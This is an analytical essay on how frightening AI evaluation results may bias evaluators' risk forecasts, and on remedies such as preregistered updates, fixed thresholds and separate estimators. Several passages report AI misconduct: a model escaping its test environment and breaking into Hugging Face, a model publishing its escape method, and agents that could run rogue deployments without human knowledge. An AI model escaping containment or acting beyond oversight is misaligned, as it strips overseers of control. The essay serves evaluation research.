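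Those people weren't AI insiders, and professional forecasters did better on the economy. Todd says that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and that there have been none. They may have been right because two errors cancelled out. If someone had told them in early 2025 how good models would be at maths and programming by late 2026, many would probably have predicted larger economic effects and been less accurate.

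The best-known warning by insiders came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to write fake news, spam and abuse. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, and published the full model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

The original announcement featured a fluent news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI stated that the model had needed ten tries to produce it, which most people who remember the story have forgotten. OpenAI also said that the model wrote reasonable text only about half the time, even on familiar subjects.

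Many people now treat the episode as a false alarm. OpenAI never stated a probability, however, so we can't say how wrong it was. It also described the delay as an experiment in responsible publication, which could make sense even if the chance of harm was low. Perhaps the delay itself prevented misuse. But two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model in August 2019, and no obvious wave of misuse followed, so the delay probably wasn't the main reason for the calm. (Text written by a model carries no label, and some misuse could have gone unnoticed.)

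The kinds of misuse that OpenAI listed did become common a few years later, once models wrote much better and cost very little to run. The warning therefore looks better as a forecast about language models in general than about GPT-2. An evaluator who has just been impressed by a particular model may easily confuse the two, because that model is the one that seems dangerous.

### Biological risk

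The median specialist in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study put the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models reached several capabilities. One of these was matching top virologists on a troubleshooting test, which most of the specialists didn't expect until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did it in April 2025, before the study came out.

Underestimating a capability can therefore lead people to underestimate a harm. A specialist who hadn't heard about o3 might have gone on saying 0.3% when their own reasoning supported something higher. (It needn't have supported the full 1.5%, which depended on other capabilities as well.)

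It is much harder to say whether 0.3% or 1.5% is closer to the truth, because each year without such an epidemic is only slight evidence for the lower figure. Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely should favour 0.3% by only about 50.3 to 49.7 after one such year, and by ten to one after around 190.

In a randomised trial published in February 2026, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting tasks of the kind involved in producing a virus. One group could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Apparently, a model can match experts on a written test and still give beginners little help in the laboratory.

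The trial could have missed a substantial benefit from AI. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of about 0.7 to 2.6 times. Newer models may also help more. Still, the specialists may have made opposite errors, predicting that AI would reach the test score later than it did and overestimating the harm that would follow.

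### The warning about Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Two months later Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence. It found a real jump in the ability to turn flaws into working attacks, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. So Anthropic's staff, who saw the results first, were right about the model's ability to exploit flaws but may have overstated its ability to find them.

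A seven-month lead also limits what the restriction could achieve, because other models would have reached the same ability by about November if the old trend had continued.

Outsiders were divided on the motive. In June the technology blog Techdirt described Anthropic's announcement as somewhere between an appropriate level of caution and "the greatest marketing hype ever", and said people in the industry found the model useful but "not magical". By then Anthropic had released a model of the same class to the public, with extra safeguards. Within days somebody bypassed them, the American government imposed export controls, and Anthropic shut off access. This is evidence that the safeguards were imperfect, but not that anyone had come to harm, since officials can be alarmed by a test result just as evaluators can.

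That same month, Fadilpašić (2026), in *'Act now'*, reported a warning by the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away. Evidence of real attacks came later. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a July incident in which a model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By mid-August, suspected Chinese state hackers had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country. Booz Allen sells cyber defence, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also recorded a sharp rise in AI-assisted attacks in November.

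If the warning meant that models with this sort of ability would soon take part in real attacks, it was right. But people didn't need to have seen Mythos Preview to predict that. In the autumn of 2025, months before it announced the new model, Anthropic had reported an espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. An outsider who expected more such attacks would also have been right.

Anthropic based its decision on a narrower claim, that releasing Mythos Preview to everyone in April would have caused serious harm. Nobody can check that claim, because Anthropic didn't make that release. The later attacks don't show whether the claim was right, since the attackers used other systems and defenders had several months to prepare.

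### Warnings that prevent the harm

A warning about AI, like a warning of terrorism, can look like a false alarm because it worked. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) states that defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. If attackers would otherwise have used 1% of these flaws, the effort closed off about 330 ways into other people's computers, but if they would never have found any, it prevented no attacks. In either case, we would see the same number of flaws and no attacks through them.

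Ordinary scoring penalises forecasters when their warnings lead people to reduce the risk. Suppose someone correctly says there is a 20% chance of a major attack if nobody acts. People act, and the chance falls to 5%. On average, the forecaster will get a Brier score of 0.070, while a colleague who said 5% all along will get a better (lower) score of 0.048. The colleague may have foreseen the response or may have missed the danger. Over a few years, such scores could give a careless forecaster a better record than a careful one.

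Forecasters can avoid some of this by giving separate estimates of the risk with and without precautions. In the biological risk study, the median specialist thought that better safeguards on models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would bring the yearly risk back down from 1.5% to 0.4%. If governments adopt those measures, a decade without such an event won't be evidence against the 1.5% estimate. But only one of the two estimates ever gets tested.

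Sometimes other people's actions create a comparison group. Some software projects received early help from Mythos Preview, and others of similar size and importance didn't. If attackers later broke into the projects without early help far more often, that would suggest the warning had prevented harm. The comparison would need care, because Anthropic presumably helped the most important projects first, and attackers most want to break into those projects too.

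It would be just as wrong to assume that someone prevented every harm that didn't occur. An independent copy of GPT-2 was available for months, and little seemed to happen. With Mythos Preview, defenders fixed many real flaws. The evidence that harm was prevented is much stronger for Mythos Preview, but it is far from enough to estimate how much harm there would have been.

### Other ways in which insiders differ

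Insiders often know things that others don't. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy between 10 and 13 November and published the result on 1 December. In late November, a member of the testing team could have forecast with certainty that a model would solve Zero Energy by the end of the year. An outsider who said 20% would have scored far worse, but the insider's advantage would have come from seeing the result early, not from better judgment of evidence or from being alarmed. Company leaders may have a larger advantage of this kind, since they can see models months before release.

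Insiders' forecasts may also differ because of who chooses to work at AI companies. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity. People who already expect rapid and dangerous progress are presumably more likely to apply there. Suppose 80% of recruits already expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 when they accepted the job. Then 41 points of the 52-point gap between staff and public in Anthropic's survey would have existed before the recruits saw any internal results. Only 11 points would be left for the effects of what happened afterwards, including ordinary learning, conversations with colleagues and any fright.

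Anthropic is now a public company worth about $1 trillion, so staff who own shares have a financial incentive to believe that AI will soon be extremely capable, and less incentive to believe that it will soon be banned or cause a disaster. This would push their capability forecasts up and might push their harm forecasts down. When progress was faster than almost anyone expected, the upward bias would also have made their capability forecasts more accurate by luck.

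A fair comparison would need insiders with the same information, incentives and prior worry, only some of whom had read the alarming transcripts. No published comparison comes close. Superforecasters, company leaders and academic researchers differ on all of these factors, and the public differs from Anthropic's staff on most of them.

### A study that would isolate exposure

Researchers could measure the effect of emotion much more directly by changing how upsetting a test looks without changing what it shows. An AI company could build one practice network and present it as either a children's hospital or a garden furniture shop, with identical computers, defences and number of attempts. Each evaluator would read transcripts of a model breaking into one version, chosen at random, and then estimate how often the next model would succeed on the same network.

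The victim's name is not evidence of a model's skill, provided the evaluators know that the model treated both versions alike. So if people who read about the hospital gave higher estimates, the difference would almost certainly come from their reaction to the story. The researchers would also ask how upset people were, to check that the hospital version was more disturbing. Each evaluator could read both kinds of story, about different tests. The same person would then give both sets of estimates, which would remove most of the effect of how worried each person already was.

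The evaluators would state probabilities before and after reading the written results. The researchers could then calculate how far the results should have moved each estimate and compare that with how far it moved.

Researchers would need to ask about harm separately. Reading about a hospital is a good reason to think that an attack would be worse, but not that attacks on companies in general are more likely. Evaluators could therefore forecast, for example, how many AI-assisted attacks the National Cyber Security Centre will record next month. They could also estimate the chance of a catastrophe by 2035. Researchers could not score that estimate in time for it to be useful, but they could see whether reading about the hospital had changed it.

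Testing whether one group is more accurate takes much more data than testing whether it is more alarmed. Suppose that certain events happen 30% of the time, and that people say 30% after the furniture story and 40% after the hospital story. A study with a moderate number of evaluators could easily detect that ten-point shift. But the average Brier scores would be 0.21 and 0.22, and luck in which events happened could easily hide such a small difference. The study would need about 340 unrelated questions for the expected difference to be twice the typical error due to chance. If the hospital story raised estimates by 20 points, about 84 questions would be enough.

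To solve this problem, several companies and institutes would have to pool results from many different models and tests, probably over more than a year. Recruiting more evaluators wouldn't solve it, because they would all be forecasting the same events. Asking 340 questions about one new model wouldn't either, because a single jump in ability could determine the answers to most of them, as it did for the forecasters Todd scored.

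Even this study would measure only the effect of a brief fright. To measure the effect of years of the work, researchers would have to record new recruits' risk estimates before their first day and then follow them, including those who quit. They would also need to follow colleagues on similar pay who got the same results as plain written summaries instead of transcripts. They should assign people to the two groups at random, because those who volunteered to read transcripts might already be the most worried, or the least.

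## Which working practices reduce the distortion without losing the information?

The most promising practice is for evaluators to write down, before a test, what they expect to happen and how each possible result would change their estimates. This takes little effort and doesn't depend on anybody staying calm. Training in probability has better experimental support, but those experiments used political forecasts, not alarming test results. Counselling and limits on exposure are worth having for evaluators' health alone, but researchers have hardly tested whether they make anyone's estimates more accurate.

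### Deciding in advance what a result would mean

Someone who sees a result first and interprets it afterwards can easily come to believe that they expected it, or that it proves more than it does. *Reproducibility* (2025) describes how scientists in other fields guard against this with preregistration, which means publishing their predictions and planned experiments before they collect data. Reviewers can then tell a prediction from an explanation devised later. AI research venues don't require preregistration.

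An evaluation team could preregister how its estimates will change in the same way. Suppose a team is about to give a new model ten attempts at taking over a practice network, to help judge whether the model could reliably take over real company networks with weak security. The team currently puts the chance that it could at 10%. It agrees to count three or more successes as a pass. It puts the chance of a pass at 20%, and thinks that a model with the ability would pass 80% of the time.

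By Bayes' rule, a pass should raise the estimate to 40% (0.10 × 0.80 ÷ 0.20), and a failure should lower it to 2.5% (0.10 × 0.20 ÷ 0.80). The team writes down both numbers.

Writing down in advance what the risk estimate will be after a pass and after a failure can expose a mistake before anyone sees an alarming result. For example, a team might estimate the risk at 10% and plan to raise it to 40% if the model passes a dangerous-capability test, but leave it at 10% if the model fails. If the team thinks a pass has a 20% chance, its average estimate after the test would be 16%. It should therefore either raise its estimate now or think harder about what a failure would mean.

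The team runs the test, and the model succeeds four times. In one run it deletes the backups, and a team member who reads that transcript wants to raise the estimate to 70%. Under the plan, the estimate should be 40%, so the others ask what in the transcript the plan didn't allow for. Perhaps the model got in through a flaw that nobody had planted. If the team thinks this is twice as likely from a model with the ability as from one without it, the odds rise from 40:60 to 80:60, and the estimate rises to 57%. If the member can say only that the run was horrible to read, the estimate stays at 40%. The team records the 70% either way, because it may turn out to be the better forecast.

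Fear can still influence the team's judgement that the flaw was "twice as likely", since they make that judgement after seeing the result. But colleagues can debate a factor of two much more easily than a general sense of alarm.

The main drawback of planning updates in advance is that nobody can plan for every surprise, and a red-teamer's job is to find surprises. Gillespie and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that it starts with a hypothesis about where the risks are highest and adjusts along the way. Probably nobody had planned an update for Claude Mythos Preview posting its escape method on public websites. After a surprise like that, a team can design a new test around it and forecast the result, but this takes time, and evaluators have the least time just before a release.

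No published study has compared evaluators who wrote such plans with evaluators who didn't. The argument for writing them comes from research on hindsight, including the finding that people misremembered their own estimates of terrorism risk after a year.

### Fixing the score that triggers action

Gillespie and colleagues write that the main rule of moderation in the early days of social media was "Feel bad? Take it down". Under that rule, whether a post stayed up could depend on who reviewed it and how many similar posts they had already seen. An AI company would have the same problem if it decided how to respond to each alarming result as it came in. Companies' safety frameworks are meant to avoid this by specifying in advance which capabilities will lead to stronger safeguards.

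A fixed threshold guards against numbness as well as fright, because the twentieth alarming result triggers the same action as the first. It also makes it harder for a company that wants to release a model to decide, after seeing an alarming result, that the result is acceptable.

An evaluation team could use existing models to work out where a threshold should go, and commit to it before seeing the next model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) uses a similar method to address the concern that people who use AI models in research can try different settings until one gives the result they want. The researchers first tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models. In March 2026 they preregistered the thresholds, the datasets and the rules for which future models would count, and then tested six models released after that date.

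The team should also fix the number of attempts, or many of the decisions will depend on luck. With a threshold of 3 successes in 10, a model that succeeds 20% of the time will reach it in about 32% of tests, while one that succeeds 40% of the time will miss it in about 17%. If the team makes 50 attempts and sets the threshold at 15, those errors fall to about 6% and 5%.

A threshold can be set at the wrong level, and a model may do something dangerous that the score doesn't measure. Companies should therefore treat reaching the threshold as enough reason to act, but not the only possible reason. A threshold also determines only what the company does, so an evaluator can follow it exactly and still have a badly distorted estimate of the risk.

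### Keeping the failures in view

Evaluators should report the number of attempts beside every success, because one success can justify a large change in a risk estimate if it took one attempt and almost none if it took 50. This adds only a line to a report. AISI already does it, for example by reporting that Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

Reporting the number may correct people's estimates without calming them, just as knowing the exact chance of an electric shock made little difference to how much people would pay to avoid it. The number can also get lost when people pass the news on, so it should go in the same sentence as the success, not in an appendix.

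Red-teamers have a related problem because nearly everything they read is bad. Pendse and colleagues suggest occasionally showing them creative and positive material made with AI, as a reminder that the worst outputs aren't typical. This might lift their mood, but it would improve their estimates more if the company drew the examples at random from real conversations, because a selection of only good outputs is as unrepresentative as a selection of only bad ones. Random sampling would raise privacy problems, so the company would need users' permission or a good way to remove personal details.

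### Separating the people who watch from the people who estimate

A company could also ask people who never saw the demonstration to estimate the risk. One group would run the test and fill in a standard record of the attempts, successes, conditions and any help the model received. A second group would read only that record and estimate probabilities. This should reduce the influence of vivid details, provided that the first group keeps emotive words like "chilling" out of the record.

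Outside reviews of companies' risk reports come fairly close to this arrangement. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assessed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic shared drafts of its report, including an unredacted one, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, and in May it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of its models automating research and development.

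These reviews don't test whether separation improves accuracy, because nobody compared the reviewers' forecasts with those of people who had watched the tests. METR's staff also test models themselves, so they too are exposed to alarming results. The May review shows a limit of working from documents. Anthropic's argument depended substantially on unpublished evidence, such as an internal survey of how staff used its models, and METR had seen only some of that evidence.

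The main objection to separation is that it loses what observers know but can't easily write down. Someone who has watched a hundred runs may notice that a model recovers from mistakes in a new way, long before the evaluation form has a place to record it. The engineers who handled the space shuttle's damaged seals estimated the danger far better than managers who relied on reports. Separation also gives an organisation an excuse to ignore a true warning, since it can dismiss the people who saw the danger as too emotional to judge it.

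Researchers can partly address this by recording estimates from both the people who observed an evaluation and the people who only read the record of it, then scoring them later. Suppose the observers put the chance that the next model will pass a harder test at 40%, and the readers put it at 15%. Before anyone decides what to do, the observers write down what they think the record left out, and the readers estimate again. If the readers move to 35%, most of the gap came from missing information. If they stay at 15%, the observers may be overreacting or may know something they can't put into words. After enough tests, the scores would show which group to trust more.

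That could take years, because small differences in accuracy show up only over hundreds of unrelated questions, and scoring will never show whose estimates are more accurate for catastrophes. The company has to decide about this model now. It could act on the higher estimate whenever a delay would do little harm. This would produce some false alarms, but it would prevent managers from using the readers' estimates to overrule the observers.

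### Combining estimates before discussion

If one frightened person speaks first, colleagues may give higher risk estimates than they would have given alone. A team can prevent this by having everyone first write down an estimate privately. The team then looks at the estimates without names, discusses the reasons for them, collects a second private estimate from each person and takes the median or average. The RAND Corporation developed a procedure of this kind, the Delphi method, in the 1950s.

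Averaging several people's estimates reduces error because their separate errors partly cancel out. If five people each typically miss by 20 points and their errors are unrelated, their average will typically miss by about 9 points. But errors they share don't cancel. If half of the variance in their errors comes from having watched the same upsetting demonstration, the average of five people will typically miss by about 15 points, and the average of 100 people by about 14. So a company gains more from adding a few people who didn't watch the demonstration than from polling everyone who did.

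Discussion can help a lot. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) asked volunteers to forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. They randomly assigned the volunteers to work alone, to work alone but see other people's forecasts, or to discuss questions online in teams of up to 25. They also randomly assigned some to about 45 minutes of training in probability. They measured accuracy with Brier scores, which run from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.50.

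| Forecasters in the first year | Forecasts in a question's first week | Forecasts in its last week |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Alone, trained | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Saw others' forecasts, untrained | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Saw others' forecasts, trained | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| In a team, trained | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Teams had their largest advantage over people working alone late in the period a question was open, after members had weeks to find and share news. A group that meets on the afternoon of an alarming test is more like a team in the first week, when untrained teams did only slightly better than individuals. The teams had also been told how to criticise each other's reasoning constructively, and they had not shared a frightening experience.

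These scores measure individual forecasts, so they don't show whether an average of independent estimates would have beaten the teams. They are a good reason to keep discussion, but they don't show whether people should give private estimates before it. Doing so takes only a few minutes and preserves a record of what each person thought before hearing anyone else.

### Training and feedback

The 45-minute training taught people to start from base rates, average several estimates and watch for common mistakes such as overconfidence. It addresses the mistake of starting with the transcript and never asking how often similar results have led to harm. The benefit lasted long after the session. Over four years of the tournament, trained forecasters' scores were between 6% and 12% better than untrained forecasters', and forecasts whose explanations mentioned base rates tended to be more accurate.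 Having taken part in an earlier year didn't by itself significantly improve people's scores, so years of evaluating models may not make researchers well calibrated.

The practice also requires feedback. Tournament questions closed after about 100 days on average, and forecasters could see their scores. Evaluators could get feedback sooner, because a test may produce a result within hours. An evaluator who forecasts two results a week will have about 100 scored forecasts in a year, enough for a rough check of their calibration.

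Base rates can mislead people during rapid change, which may be why superforecasters did so badly at predicting AI performance on the Mathematical Olympiad. If the base rate is how often models have done something before, it will be zero for every new capability. A better base rate would be how much each new model has improved on the last one, or how often a new model has passed a test that its predecessor failed.

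There may be no good base rate for harm, and nobody has tested whether this training helps people who are frightened when they make the forecast. It still seems worth doing, since it takes only 45 minutes.

### Naming the source of a mood

The remaining practices address the feeling itself. If a bad mood from one task is affecting an unrelated estimate, it might help to notice where the mood came from. In *Mood as Information*, Schwarz and Clore (2003) look back on two experiments they published in 1983. In one, students sat in a small soundproofed room and described a happy or sad event from their lives. The researchers told some of them that the room tended to make people tense and depressed. Sad memories made students less satisfied with their lives, but the effect was smaller when they could blame the room for their mood.

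In the second experiment, an interviewer telephoned students on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. Students gave lower ratings on rainy days, unless the interviewer had first asked about the weather.

Later studies have not supported the weather effect. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) describes an Australian survey with 90,000 observations and an American one with a million people, neither of which found an effect of weather on life satisfaction. The original effect was also implausibly large. It was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, more than the gap of about 1.5 points between recently married and recently widowed people.

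Simonsohn adds that this doesn't refute the theory that people use their moods as information. The large surveys didn't measure mood or draw anyone's attention to its source. But if rain doesn't lower life satisfaction, the telephone experiment can't be good evidence that mentioning the rain removes the effect. The experiment in the room and later studies that Schwarz and Clore cite are better support.

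Before estimating the risk of cyberattacks, an evaluator could write a sentence such as "I feel bad because I spent the morning on violent images." This takes a few seconds and should help most with moods whose source is easy to forget. Schwarz and Clore point out that people who are angry or afraid usually know why, so the feeling is less likely to affect their other judgements until it fades into a general bad mood. Distortion may therefore be more likely in the afternoon, when the evaluator has stopped thinking about the images but still feels low.

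The method can also lead people to discount feelings that carry relevant information. The students' sadness came from their own memories, which were relevant to how their lives were going, but they discounted it after they were given the false explanation that the room had caused it. A manager who tells a worried evaluator "you're just tired" could lead them to dismiss a sound judgement in the same way.

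### Reinterpreting what one sees

Reappraisal means deliberately thinking about something differently to make it less upsetting. One form is distancing, which means imagining the event as far away or long ago. In *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* (Mayiwar and Björklund, 2021), 643 Americans thought of something about the pandemic that frightened or angered them. Half described it as though it were happening right then, and the other half imagined their lives ten years later.

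Among people who wrote about a fear, distancing reduced reported fear from 5.3 to 3.2 on a seven-point scale. It had a much smaller effect on their risk estimates, which were a third of a point more optimistic on another seven-point scale. Across the whole experiment, distancing had no significant effect on whether people preferred a safe plan or a gamble. So a technique that greatly reduces fear may barely change risk estimates.

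The experiment doesn't show whether the calmer people were more accurate. The questions were about events such as being unable to find a job for six months or marrying someone wealthy, and nobody checked what happened. There was also no comparison group that skipped both exercises, so describing the event vividly could have caused the difference by making people more pessimistic.

Other research is mixed on whether reappraisal helps people use probabilities. Mayiwar and Björklund cite one study in which taking a distant observer's view made people weigh probabilities better. They cite another in which people who habitually reappraised took more risks and responded less to changes in the probability and size of a loss. *Why Do We Take Risks?* also links reappraisal to this lower sensitivity. An evaluator who became calmer but paid less attention to whether the risk was 1% or 10% would be worse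 at the job.

An evaluator using reappraisal should also change their point of view without changing the facts, for example by asking, "How will this result look to me in a year?" Telling themselves "It's only a simulation" makes a factual claim, which was wrong in the Claude incidents.

### Rotation, limits and support

Pendse and colleagues borrow most of their proposals for red-teamers from other professions. Actors use routines to step out of a disturbing role, so red-teamers could keep a separate computer profile for playing an attacker and discuss the experience with colleagues afterwards. Social workers do better with a varied caseload, so managers could rotate red-teamers between projects. Content moderators shrink images and turn off the sound to limit how much the material affects them. Pendse and colleagues also suggest paying experienced moderators to provide peer support.

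The evidence for these measures covers distress but not risk estimates. In a survey of moderators that Pendse and colleagues cite, those who talked to coworkers were less distressed, as were those whose employers offered mental health services. Using the services wasn't significantly linked to lower distress, perhaps because the people who used them were worse off to begin with.

Support might improve estimates indirectly. Pendse and colleagues cite research suggesting that prolonged stress makes people less creative, and propose testing whether better care would help red-teamers find more weaknesses. People who sleep well may also make fewer careless mistakes with probabilities. These are reasonable guesses, but a company shouldn't assume that its counselling programme has corrected its researchers' risk estimates.

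Some of these measures could make estimates worse. Talking to colleagues after a bad day may spread alarm as well as relieve it, so people should record their own estimates first. Rotation removes people who have become numb or fearful, but also those who remember how last year's model behaved. If the person leaving and the person arriving both estimated risk from the same results for a month, the team would keep some of that experience and could see whether the veteran had become much calmer than the newcomer.

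### What AI evaluators do now

The available documentation shows evaluators using only some of these practices. Besides reporting attempts, a few forecast results. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, tried six forecasting methods on the past results of 38 models, then published forecasts of benchmark scores up to early 2027. These forecasts project capability from past trends and don't include plans for how a given result would change anyone's estimate of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute collected such plans before a laboratory trial, but from outside forecasters and specialists, not from the people running the tests.

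Preregistration is still mostly a recommendation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes it in a checklist for reporting evaluations, which covers whether developers publicly committed to the intended claims and the rules for choosing tasks before they built the test. OpenAI's account of its work with outside red-teamers mentions mental health resources and informed consent. No evaluator appears to have published separate risk estimates from people who watched a test and people who only read the results.

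Outside assessment has gone furthest, though it has moved towards closer contact with the models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. METR had more independence than in earlier work, but any company could withdraw without the public finding out. Outsiders may be less exposed to a company's internal mood, but METR acknowledges that the need to stay on good terms with companies affected some of its decisions.

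METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, which are groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It thought the agents couldn't make these deployments highly robust, but expected this to change substantially within months. METR lists a second exercise, covering August to October 2026, which could show whether the change went in the expected direction. It can't show how well calibrated the forecast was, because the first report's summary gave no probabilities.
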